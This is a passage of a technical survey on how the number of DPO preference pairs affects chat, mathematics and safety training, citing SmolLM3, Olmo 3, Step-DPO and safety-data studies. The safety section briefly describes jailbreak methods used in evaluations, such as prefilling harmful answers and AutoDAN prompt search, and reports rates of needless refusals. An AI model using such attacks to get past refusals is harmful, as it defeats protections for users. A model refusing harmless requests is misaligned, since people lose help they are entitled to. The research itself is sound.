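Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports a similar experiment over a wider range. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer either directly or after extended thinking. For the thinking mode, it took prompts from the *Tülu 3* preference mix and generated answers with the same two Qwen models that the Olmo team used, again treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one in each pair.

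The sweep ran from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs. Performance stayed broadly stable, and even the smaller sets improved on the SFT model. With extended thinking, however, performance dropped with more than 100,000 pairs. Hugging Face describes this drop as smaller than the effect of changing the learning rate, and used 169,000 pairs for the released model.

The objective was not ordinary DPO but a variant called APO-zero, from the paper on anchored preference optimization. Leaving out a constant, its loss for a pair is

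loss = σ( r̂(x,y⁻) ) − σ( r̂(x,y⁺) )

where r̂ is the same implicit reward as in DPO. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected answer becomes less likely. Unlike DPO's, it does not depend only on the margin between them. Suppose that the implicit rewards are +0.5 for the chosen answer and −1.5 for the rejected one. The APO-zero loss is then 0.18 − 0.62 = −0.44. If both rewards drop by 1, to −0.5 and −2.5, DPO's loss is unchanged, but the APO-zero loss rises to 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30. The method thus discourages a policy from widening the margin by making both answers less likely, which might be one reason why 340,000 pairs did so little damage.

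In both the SmolLM3 and Olmo results, some measures gained little beyond about 100,000 pairs, and the loss from going further was gradual. But mathematics was the only test that kept improving in the Olmo sweep, while SmolLM3 declined in its thinking mode, which is meant for mathematics and other hard problems.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Olmo curves come from models that answer directly. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face describes overall performance in each mode, so losses on other tests could hide an AIME score that was still rising. SmolLM3 is also less than half the size of the smallest Olmo 3 model, and small models seem more prone to over-optimization.

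Drift may also damage long reasoning more easily than short answers. On the AIME 2025 problems, SmolLM3's median answer was about 2,000 tokens without extended thinking and about 16,000 with it. If, for example, drift gave the model a 1 in 20,000 chance at each token of making a mistake it couldn't recover from, about 10% of 2,000-token answers would go wrong, compared with 55% of 16,000-token answers.

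The learning-rate experiments fit this explanation. Without extended thinking, SmolLM3's results varied little with the learning rate and were best at 5 × 10⁻⁶. With extended thinking, learning rates above about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the SFT rate, made performance worse. The Olmo team also settled on much lower learning rates for its Think models than for the 7B Instruct model. Neither team tested the explanation directly, but the results suggest that for models with long reasoning, the learning rate needs to be chosen more carefully than the number of pairs.

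The results for β also suggest that the problem was too much drift from the reference model. In the SmolLM3 experiments, a β of 0.1 worked best in both modes, and a lower value left the model worse than it had been after SFT. In DPO, a low β lets the policy move further from the reference model, because the same implicit reward then requires a larger change in probability. The *Playbook* says the opposite, that a low β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

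### Pairs from checked mathematics answers

The delta-learning pairs were all made without checking whether answers were correct. In mathematics, a program can check answers, so a developer can sample several solutions to a problem and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) did this on GSM8K, sampling 30 solutions per problem and forming ten pairs from them. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round from about 6,000 problems. It trained the model on these pairs with a likelihood term added to the loss, then repeated the process with the improved model.

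When pairs are built by checking answers, the number available depends on the model's ability. A problem yields no pair if the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. In the third and fourth rounds, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, hoping to still get enough incorrect solutions. Chat datasets don't run out of pairs in this way, because a judge can almost always prefer one of two correct and polite answers.

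More sampling can bring in problems that would otherwise be missing. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, six attempts include a correct one with a probability of 26%, twelve attempts with 46% and thirty with 79%. The same figures apply to finding a mistake on a problem that it solves 95% of the time. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, over three rounds of a DPO variant for solutions that take several turns:

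| Solutions sampled per problem | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Increasing the number of solutions per problem from 6 to 12 raised the MATH score by 2 points, a clear difference, but going from 12 to 30 made no measurable difference. The scores did not decline, unlike the chat win rates reported by Xiao and colleagues, which fell beyond 20 answers per prompt. In mathematics, the extra samples mainly increased the number of problems that had a pair at all, whereas in chat they made the contrast within each pair more extreme.

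The likelihood term was central to the first mathematics project's method, but the second, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found that it lowered performance and concluded that it contributed to the collapse of the model's range of answers. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, the same kind of term prevented a collapse. Whether a larger set of mathematics pairs is safe may therefore depend on details of the loss that are still unsettled.

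### Pairs of single steps

A label that correctly marks a whole solution as wrong may not show where the error is. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model looking for the smallest positive x for which x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The model correctly works out that 2104 − 4609 is −2505. It then adds 12 × 210 to get a positive number, but writes 30 instead of 15, and so answers 6 instead of 3. Ordinary DPO would make the whole solution less likely, including the correct steps before the error.

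Step-DPO makes each preference pair from a single reasoning step. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in a solution, and the correct steps before it are added to the prompt. The model then continues from there several times. The chosen response is the first step of a continuation that reaches the right final answer, and the rejected response is the original wrong step. The loss is otherwise the same as in DPO.

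Lai and colleagues compared the methods using 5,000 pairs, and their main results used 10,000. Putting the two experiments together gives a short scaling curve for accuracy on MATH:

| Starting model | After SFT | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

On MATH, differences smaller than about 1.4 points could be noise. Ordinary DPO's gains are below that threshold on both models, as are all the differences on the 7B model. On the 72B model, 5,000 step-level pairs brought a clear gain of 2.4 points, and doubling the set added another 0.6, which may be noise. The square-root-log law would predict a gain of only about 0.1 points from doubling.

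The larger models generally gained more from the same 10,000 pairs. Qwen2-7B gained 1.0 point, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 and Qwen2-72B gained 3.0. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused potential after SFT. Experiments on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to how many mathematics pairs to use for a large one.

Ordinary DPO gave a weak result at 5,000 pairs, but it might have worked with more. Errors fall in different places in different solutions, so over a large set the penalties on correct steps may partly cancel out while the penalties on real mistakes add up. If so, marking the wrong step would teach the model the same thing with fewer pairs. Testing this would require running both methods at several much larger sizes. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea with a reward model that automatically scores every step, not just the first wrong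 one.

The source of the answers can matter more than their number. Hugging Face cites a comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. DPO on a fixed set of answers raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 47.4% to 53.7%. Accuracy reached 58.9% when the current version of the model generated new answers every 100 updates, and 58.7% when it did so at every update. Reinforcement learning gave 58.1%. With a fixed set of pairs, accuracy in mathematics can therefore level off because the model no longer makes the mistakes those pairs contain, and adding more answers from the original model would not fix that.

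### Possible reasons for the difference

The best-supported explanation for the long rise on AIME is that delta-learning pairs teach a model to write longer answers, which give it more room to work through a problem. The chosen answer in these pairs comes from the larger model, and larger models tend to write more, so it is usually the longer one, by 564 tokens or more in a fifth of the pairs. When the Olmo team filtered its chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, the model wrote less and its AIME and MATH scores fell. The team accepted the lower scores because it preferred the shorter answers, and the length-controlled model turned out better after reinforcement learning.

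An experiment with SmolLM3 also links longer answers to higher rewards in mathematics. When Hugging Face used reinforcement learning to improve the model's mode without extended thinking, rewards and answer lengths rose together until the model was reasoning at length even in that mode. Penalizing long answers shortened them but also lowered the reward.

The strongest evidence may come from an experiment in which the Olmo team trained a development model on a broad baseline mix of prompts and on versions of that mix with one subject removed or increased. DPO on the baseline mix raised the MATH score from 56.2 to 67.3. The score was 67.2 without the mathematics prompts, and 66.4 when the team replaced half of the mix with additional mathematics prompts. Pairs about other subjects were enough to produce almost the whole gain in mathematics, so the model must have learned some general habit,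 perhaps writing out more of its working.

The length experiments don't show whether answers keep getting longer beyond 100,000 pairs, or whether that is why AIME scores continue to rise. Plotting answer length at each point of the sweep would do much to answer these questions. Length also can't easily explain why ZebraLogic scores stopped improving, since room for more working would presumably help with logic puzzles too.

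Another possible explanation is that a large mathematics set contains less label noise than a chat set, because its labels don't depend on anyone's taste. This is plausible for pairs built from checked answers, but it can't be the main reason for the Olmo result. The Olmo pairs are all built by the same rule whatever the subject, and mathematics prompts make up only about a tenth of the final Instruct set. If removing those prompts has no effect, the accuracy of their labels shouldn't have one either. Correct labels also didn't make ordinary DPO effective in the *Step-DPO* comparison. To test the explanation directly, one could swap a known share of the labels in a mathematics set and in a chat set, and check whether the best number of pairs changes in each.

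The third explanation is that judges of chat answers may reward features such as tone, structure and thoroughness, which a model can learn from relatively few pairs. Once the model has learned them, further training can only exaggerate them. Saeidi and colleagues found the best MT-Bench scores at 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, which would fit this explanation. So would the finding in *WorldPM* that reward models learn to prefer long answers almost at once.

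Later training of the Olmo models shows that chat and math scores can move in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning after DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's AIME 2024 score from 35.2 to 67.8, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. But reinforcement learning is a different method with different rewards, so this result doesn't show what the model had learned after 100,000 preference pairs. To test the idea, judges could rate style and content separately at each number of pairs to see whether style levels off first. Even if it does, that wouldn't explain the ZebraLogic scores, which stopped improving over the same range of pair counts as AlpacaEval's, because logic puzzles aren't graded on style.

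## How many pairs safety training needs

Developers also use preference pairs to make models safer. In a typical safety pair, the prompt asks for something harmful, the chosen answer refuses or responds harmlessly, and the rejected answer complies. Refusing looks much simpler than chat or mathematics, so it might take far fewer pairs to learn, though that depends partly on which failures a team counts.

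### Harmful answers, successful attacks and needless refusals

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A program can estimate this by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", but a model can also respond safely without them. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one Mistral model that used no refusal phrase in 89% of its answers, yet GPT-4o rated only 3% of its answers as clearly harmful. Many studies therefore have a language model judge each answer. They report the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

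The attack success rate is the same share for requests that an attacker has altered to get past the model's refusals. The attacker might add a string of tokens found by automated search, or write the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure needless refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for these, uses prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

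Automated judges seem to miss a good deal of harm. For one DPO model in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rated 14.4% of the answers as harmful, while human annotators rated 30.5% as harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 answers. The labels agreed on 93% of the answers, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements GPT-4o-mini had labelled a harmful answer as safe. Rates from such judges are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers.

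### Learning to refuse and learning what to refuse

A refusal can be almost the same for any request, while a helpful answer has to fit its prompt. A pair that makes the model more likely to refuse one harmful request should therefore do the same for many others. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) adds that harmlessness is a more objective preference than helpfulness, which would make it easier to learn from comparisons.

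However, a quickly learned refusal may be shallow. Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary DPO on about 7,400 safety pairs. The trained models gave harmful answers to 23.5% of plain harmful requests, and an attack that supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 45% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap suggests that the models had mostly learned how to begin a refusal.

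The model also has to recognize harm, and this seems to take more data. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates requests with harmful intent from requests that involve harmful facts. For example, a model that hasn't learned that acetomorphine is heroin may give dosage advice for it, just as it would for acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

With 14,000 safety pairs, DPO raised the share of safe answers from 65% to 90% on requests with harmful intent, but only from 57% to 71% on requests involving harmful facts. In a separate DPO experiment, Tan and colleagues increased the number of pairs about harmful facts from 0 to 100,000. Safety on requests involving harmful facts kept improving, while safety on requests with harmful intent levelled off. More than 3,000 pairs about harmful intent made little difference. When the team let a trained model look up information and check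 its own answers, its score on harmful facts rose from 73% to 90%. The model apparently lacked knowledge, and preference pairs are a slow way to supply it.

The number of pairs covering each type of harm matters too, but it is only loosely related to how often models respond harmfully. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the harmful response rate after ordinary DPO was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% in the others. But the models gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, which made up only 0.9% of the training set, or roughly 65 pairs. Illegal activity made up 26% of the set and still had a rate of 21.6%. Some of the categories with the highest rates, such as political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, were rare in training, but people can also reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful in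 those categories.

Training on some harms can also protect against others. Aakanksha and colleagues distinguish global harms, which people everywhere recognize as harmful, from local ones, which depend on culture or history. After SFT and DPO with only local safety examples, their model gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the global test prompts. The rate was 12.2% with only global examples and 12.9% with both kinds. Im and Li's theory predicts that each unrelated value needs its own pairs, but many harms are evidently related enough for the same pairs to cover several of them.

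### Adding safety pairs to a general mix

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* was an early attempt to measure the effect of quantity. It trained two versions of Mistral 7B on BeaverTails, a set of answers with safety labels, and tested them at several points during DPO runs of up to 11,200 pairs. By the end, a reward model's harmlessness score had risen from 1.3 to 3.5 for the version already tuned to follow instructions, but had fallen from 1.3 to −3.7 for the version without such tuning. The starting model clearly mattered more than any particular number of pairs. The paper suggests that there may be a best number, but it compared checkpoints within runs, so the effect of more pairs can't be separated from the effect of more training.

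Tan and colleagues tested larger numbers of safety pairs by adding them to about 260,000 general training examples. The safety columns below show the percentage of safe answers, and general ability is an average over 12 benchmarks. Bal-Safe consists of 10,000 difficult requests from the company's search app.

| Starting model and safety pairs | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | General ability |
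|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before DPO | 95.4 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
| 20,000 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| 60,000 | 99.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, before DPO | 93.0 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| 20,000 | 95.3 | 84.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| 60,000 | 98.2 | 90.5 | 76.6 | 71.0 |

In these DPO results, safety improved on every test for both models, contrary to Tan and colleagues' conclusion that simply adding safety data does not consistently make a model safer. They based that conclusion on a different experiment, and the paper does not name the training method used in it.

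The evidence that adding safety pairs can reduce general ability is much stronger. The first 20,000 safety pairs had almost no effect on it, but the next 40,000 lowered it by about 8 points. Those 40,000 made the whole training set only 14% larger, so a longer run is unlikely to explain the drop.

Qwen's scores on ten of the 12 general benchmarks fell by 8 to 12% of their previous values. Refusing a tenth of ordinary questions would cause roughly the same drop. Tan and colleagues describe such models as "overly safe", but their benchmarks don't measure needless refusals, so the drop could also reflect a loss of ability.

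A better mix of pairs avoided most of this drop. The 14,000 safety pairs included 10,000 about harmful facts, 3,000 about harmful intent and 1,000 that combined the two. After ordinary DPO on this set, Qwen answered 75.3% of the Bal-Safe requests safely, only 1.3 points less than with 60,000 pairs, and scored 80.3 on general ability. The team chose this mix after trying many, so the result may be slightly inflated. A modified loss that trains only on the most relevant tokens raised the Bal-Safe score to about 90%, a far larger gain than any from adding pairs.

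SFT can also provide much of the safety improvement before DPO begins. Aakanksha and colleagues mixed 5,457 safety pairs with 30,000 general ones in six languages. SFT on the chosen answers reduced harmful responses by 56.6%. Adding DPO afterwards didn't make the model any safer (the reduction was 54.7%), but it raised the win rate against the starting model on general prompts from 67.4% to 71%.

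### Smaller safety sets that match larger ones

Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs from two public safety sets and kept only the 10,931 in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two sets, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the label marks only which of the two answers is safer. A public safety set can therefore contain far fewer examples of safe behaviour than its size suggests.

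They then tested a curriculum that presents the pairs from easy to hard in three stages, using the policy from each stage as the reference model for the next. The starting models were versions without their built-in refusals. The table gives average harmful response rates on three tests. The cleaned set had about 8,700 training pairs, and a second set, built from BeaverTails, had about 36,000.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, cleaned set | Qwen3-8B, cleaned set | Qwen3-8B, BeaverTails |
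|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 | 58.5 |
| Curriculum, 50% of pairs | 12.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |
| Curriculum, 75% of pairs | 10.3 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 | 23.2 |

With 75% of the pairs, the curriculum did better than ordinary DPO on the full set in all three cases, and on BeaverTails half the pairs were enough. But Kumar and colleagues did not run ordinary DPO on the smaller sets, so the results can't show that it could have done as well with fewer pairs.

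The three curriculum rows give a better idea of the effect of size. Results were roughly flat from 50% upwards for Llama and on BeaverTails, but Qwen improved steeply on the cleaned set. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, three curriculum runs on about 7,400 pairs gave Qwen an average rate of 13.3%, much closer to its result at 75% of full size than to the 4.0% at full size.

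Ordinary DPO did far worse with the larger BeaverTails set. Qwen's harmful response rate was 58.5%, compared with 32.9% for the smaller set, and Llama's was 72.2%, compared with 23.6%. The BeaverTails set had about ten pairs for each prompt and noisier labels, and its runs had four times as many updates. Any of these could have caused the difference, but having four times as many pairs did not make up for them.

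The comparison in *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) includes random subsets, which are essential for judging the effect of quantity. The method represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers, then selects pairs whose differences are strong and point in varied directions. It selects from 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets. The table gives the average success rate over four attack and harmful-request tests.

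| Training pairs | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 25.4 |
| 10,000 at random | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| 30,000 at random | 30.8 | 18.9 |
| 10,000 selected | 23.5 | 4.4 |
| 30,000 selected | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| All 259,000 | 25.6 | 2.3 |

For Llama, the 30,000 selected pairs, 11.6% of the total, achieved 95% of the full set's improvement, while 30,000 random pairs achieved only 28%. In Qi and colleagues' chat experiments, by contrast, random tenths of a dataset nearly matched the full set. Under the square-root-log law, 30,000 pairs should give about 91% of the gain from 259,000. The random pairs may have fallen so far short because safety training depends unusually heavily on variety, and the data contain many near-duplicates of common requests but few examples of rarer ones. The shorter training run could also have held back the random subset, although the selected subset did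 well with the same number of pairs.

The Llama model scored lower with 30,000 selected pairs than with the full set on the average of a truthfulness test and a toxicity test (57.6 against 60.3). Neither test covers mathematics, code or ordinary instructions, so the experiment can't show how the additional safety pairs affected general ability.

Random pairs were much more effective on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on 30,000 of them cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that searches for disguised prompts, from 81.7% to 6.5%. The selected pairs cut it to 0.2%. Zhang, Nian and colleagues also tried keeping easy pairs, a rule that Gao, Li and colleagues had developed for chat. The resulting model resisted attacks best of those compared, with zero attack success on three tests, but it refused 39% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

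### Pairs that make the loss fall without making the model safer

Earlier work had already shown that removing safety pairs could make a model's answers safer. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, which has more than 30,000 pairs. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%, but the model's helpfulness score dropped from 2.46 to −2.86. The pairs with two safe answers had evidently taught the model to be helpful within safe limits.

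Wang, Chen and colleagues kept the number of prompts at 10,000 and changed where the answers came from. They applied DPO to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on 100 harmful requests. The averages over the six models are:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from SafeRLHF | The model's own | 56.5% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 54.8% |
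| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% |
| Original SafeRLHF pair | Original SafeRLHF pair | 25.7% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from all eleven | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of its own | 14.3% |

When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple classifier could also separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The model had probably learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, which is enough to rank the pairs correctly, so it would learn little from more pairs of the same kind.

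The team could not identify the features responsible. In tests on pairs with human-preferred answers, matching the lengths of the two answers lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting artifacts or matching relevance to the prompt did not lower it. The source of the answers made almost no difference on five general benchmarks, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

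Mixing models does not always do so much harm, since pairs chosen from all eleven models did slightly better on average than the original human-labelled ones. The worst results came when one source supplied all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones. A model's own answers worked best. Xu and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced the SafeRLHF answers with new ones from the model and labelled them with a reward model. The share of safe answers reached 99.7% after two rounds.

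### Safety in the Olmo 3 recipe

Developers rarely train on safety pairs alone. About 26,700 of the 259,922 prompts in the Instruct set from *Olmo 3* concerned safety, which is more than the entire training set in several of the experiments above. After DPO, the 7B model's safety score rose from 89.5 to 89.9, while the 32B model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The largest *Tülu 3* model also became slightly less safe during DPO.

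These results don't isolate the effect of the number of safety pairs, because the Olmo team's size sweep varied the whole preference set and the before-and-after scores reflect the combined effect of the safety pairs and the other 233,000. Both models were also fairly safe to begin with. The general pairs may have made the 32B model more willing to comply, in which case its safety score might have fallen further without the safety prompts.

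The way the pairs were built may also be a cause. Delta-learning pairs always favour the larger model's answer, even when the smaller model's is safer. The source of an answer therefore predicts its label perfectly, as in the worst sets tested by Wang, Chen and colleagues. However, neither answer in a delta-learning pair comes from the model being trained, so the problem in those sets may not carry over. Running the same recipe with safety pairs made from the model's own answers would test this explanation.

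### What a safety curve would have to measure

A useful experiment would keep the general pairs fixed and change only the number of safety pairs. With 100,000 general pairs, for instance, a team could add 0, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 safety pairs. The longest run would have only 30% more updates than the shortest. Running several seeds at each size would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

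The team would need to report needless refusals and general ability for every training set size, and test each new model against attacks unlike anything in the training data, including some optimized against that model. Kumar and colleagues measured all of these in their main experiment, where needless refusals stayed below 2%, but for the smaller sets they reported only harmful responses and how often the model ranked pairs correctly.

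To measure the effect of adding pairs, a team needs a starting model with room to improve. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to the original releases of their models, with refusals intact, the harmful response rates were between 0 and 6.7%. A curve that starts there would look flat almost regardless of the data. The tests also have to be large, because a model that gives no harmful answers to 200 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%. To tell whether more pairs reduce a rate of 1% to 0.5%, a team would need several thousand test prompts, covering enough kinds of harm to show where the added pairs helped.

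## Choosing how many pairs to collect and train on

The best number of pairs depends on the starting model, the kind of pairs and the skills that matter most, so a team can't safely copy it from a published recipe. Instead, the team can train on subsets of different sizes from the pairs it already has and check whether adding the last pairs improved the results. This comparison can be badly misleading if the training settings suit some sizes better than others.

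### How much the settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Dolci, the preference set behind the Olmo 3 Instruct models. They held back 1,300 pairs for validation and trained on the other 258,622 for one epoch in batches of 128. They varied only the learning rate and β, training each model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus one to nine others. They scored the trained models on four chat tests and seven tests with fixed answers.

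At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. If that is the gain with the best settings, the model trained on the same pairs with the worst settings scored about 120 points below the SFT model. The gap is partly due to extreme settings in the grid, and each setting had only one training seed. But it was larger than DPO's entire gain, so a badly tuned run could easily hide the effect of extra pairs.

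Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked poorly. On a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 is the worst, that choice averaged 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests. A random pick from evenly spread settings would also average 0.50. The method did poorly partly because the DPO loss depends on β, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But comparing only learning rates at the same β didn't reliably help. The correlation between low loss and the overall score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five models.

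Tuning settings on a smaller model is also risky. Of the nine settings tried at both sizes, the one that worked best at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion.

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column below uses the same scale from 0 to 1 for the result of applying the best Dolci settings to UltraFeedback:

| Model | Best learning rate and β on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Dolci settings on UltraFeedback |
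|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best settings on Dolci were the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. The sets differ in source as well as size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that larger sets may need a lower learning rate. A run on Dolci has about 4.3 times as many updates as one on UltraFeedback, and the two largest models did best on Dolci with a quarter of the learning rate, so the number of updates times the learning rate was about the same. The smallest model showed no such difference, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was always the highest one tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

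If the best learning rate does fall as a dataset grows, using one rate throughout a scaling study will distort the curve. A rate tuned on a small set will overtrain the large runs and produce a false peak, while a rate tuned on the full set will undertrain the small runs and make the extra pairs look more valuable than they are. Most published curves have this weakness, so an early peak or a steep rise is weak evidence about the pairs themselves.

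### Measuring a curve

The subsets should be random and nested. The team shuffles its prompts, then takes the first 5,000, the first 10,000, the first 20,000 and so on, with the same number of pairs per prompt throughout. Each subset then differs from the next smaller one only in the pairs added. Using a new shuffle for each training seed keeps the whole curve from depending on one random ordering.

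The training set sizes should grow by a constant factor, such as two. If the gain rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, each doubling adds about the same amount, and any flattening is easy to see. Bernardelle and Demartini used steps of 20% of their dataset, so their last step added only a quarter more pairs, which is about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Doubling also limits the total training, because all the smaller sets together contain fewer pairs than the largest one.

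At each dataset size, the team searches learning rates and values of β together, and extends the grid if the best setting is at its edge. The right range for β depends on the loss. *Olmo 3*, which also searches over dataset size, uses a β of 5 because its loss divides each log ratio by the answer's length.

Most of this search can use partial runs. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked the settings after about 30% of training, the correlation with the final ranking was between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 for the 14B model. Running nine settings to 30% and continuing only the best three takes the equivalent of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. Stopping earlier is less safe. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking for the 1.7B model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final one after 20% of training, and 0.72 after 30%. Very small sets should get full runs, since 30% of a run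 on 5,000 pairs is only 12 updates.

The tests have to match the model's purpose. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed-answer tests was ten times the best one for chat. Settings that did well on one chat test mostly did well on the others, so averaging several chat tests makes sense. Relying on a single one is risky because, for Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval's ranking of the settings correlated negatively with those of the other three chat tests. The fixed-answer tests often differed in which settings did well, and an average can hide a serious loss on one of them.

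Each dataset size also needs training runs with several seeds. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports far more variation between runs of another kind of post-training, about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test. A team therefore has to measure the variation in its own setup.

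*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how to estimate the noise in scores by training several models that differ only in their seed, averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints, and taking the standard deviation across models. It also describes a substitute that needs only one run, which is to measure the variation among that run's last checkpoints. For DPO, this substitute could underestimate the noise, because late checkpoints may barely differ once the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. It could also overestimate the noise, because late checkpoints may show a real decline from over-optimization.

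Searching over settings also biases the results. If nine settings are equally good, the one that scores highest will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Trying the same number of settings at every dataset size keeps this bias roughly equal along the curve, and retraining with the highest-scoring setting and new seeds removes most of it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a team has 80,000 pairs and is deciding whether to buy 80,000 more. Its SFT model averages 55.0 on the chosen tests. All the numbers in this example are invented. At each size, the team tunes the settings and then trains the winner with three fresh seeds. For comparison, the third column shows what it would have found with the settings tuned on 10,000 pairs:

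| Pairs | Updates | Settings from 10,000 pairs | Settings tuned at each size | Gain from the last doubling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39 | 57.4 | 58.0 | |
| 10,000 | 78 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | 156 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 313 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 0.6 |
| 80,000 | 625 | 58.7 | 61.0 | 0.3 |

When the team tunes the settings, the score keeps rising up to the full 80,000 pairs. If the team kept the settings fixed, it would conclude that 20,000 pairs are best and that adding the other 60,000 does harm.

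If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/3), or 0.41 points. A doubling must therefore add about 0.8 points to be clearly distinguishable from variation between seeds. Only the first two doublings add that much. A simple rule is to stop collecting when the gain per doubling falls below this threshold, so the team would not buy another 80,000 pairs.

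It should still train on all the pairs it has. The last two doublings together added 0.9 points, which is above the threshold, and the pairs are already paid for.

More pairs might still help after you stop. If the total gain at 80,000 pairs is 6 points, as here, but follows the square-root-log law, each doubling adds only about 0.2 points, and detecting the gain from a single doubling would take nearly 50 seeds per size. Fitting a straight line through all 15 runs against the logarithm of the number of pairs is much more sensitive and can detect an average gain of about 0.18 points per doubling. But a line can't show whether the curve has flattened at the end, so it is worth looking at both the fitted line and the gains from single doublings.

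### What labels, answers and training cost

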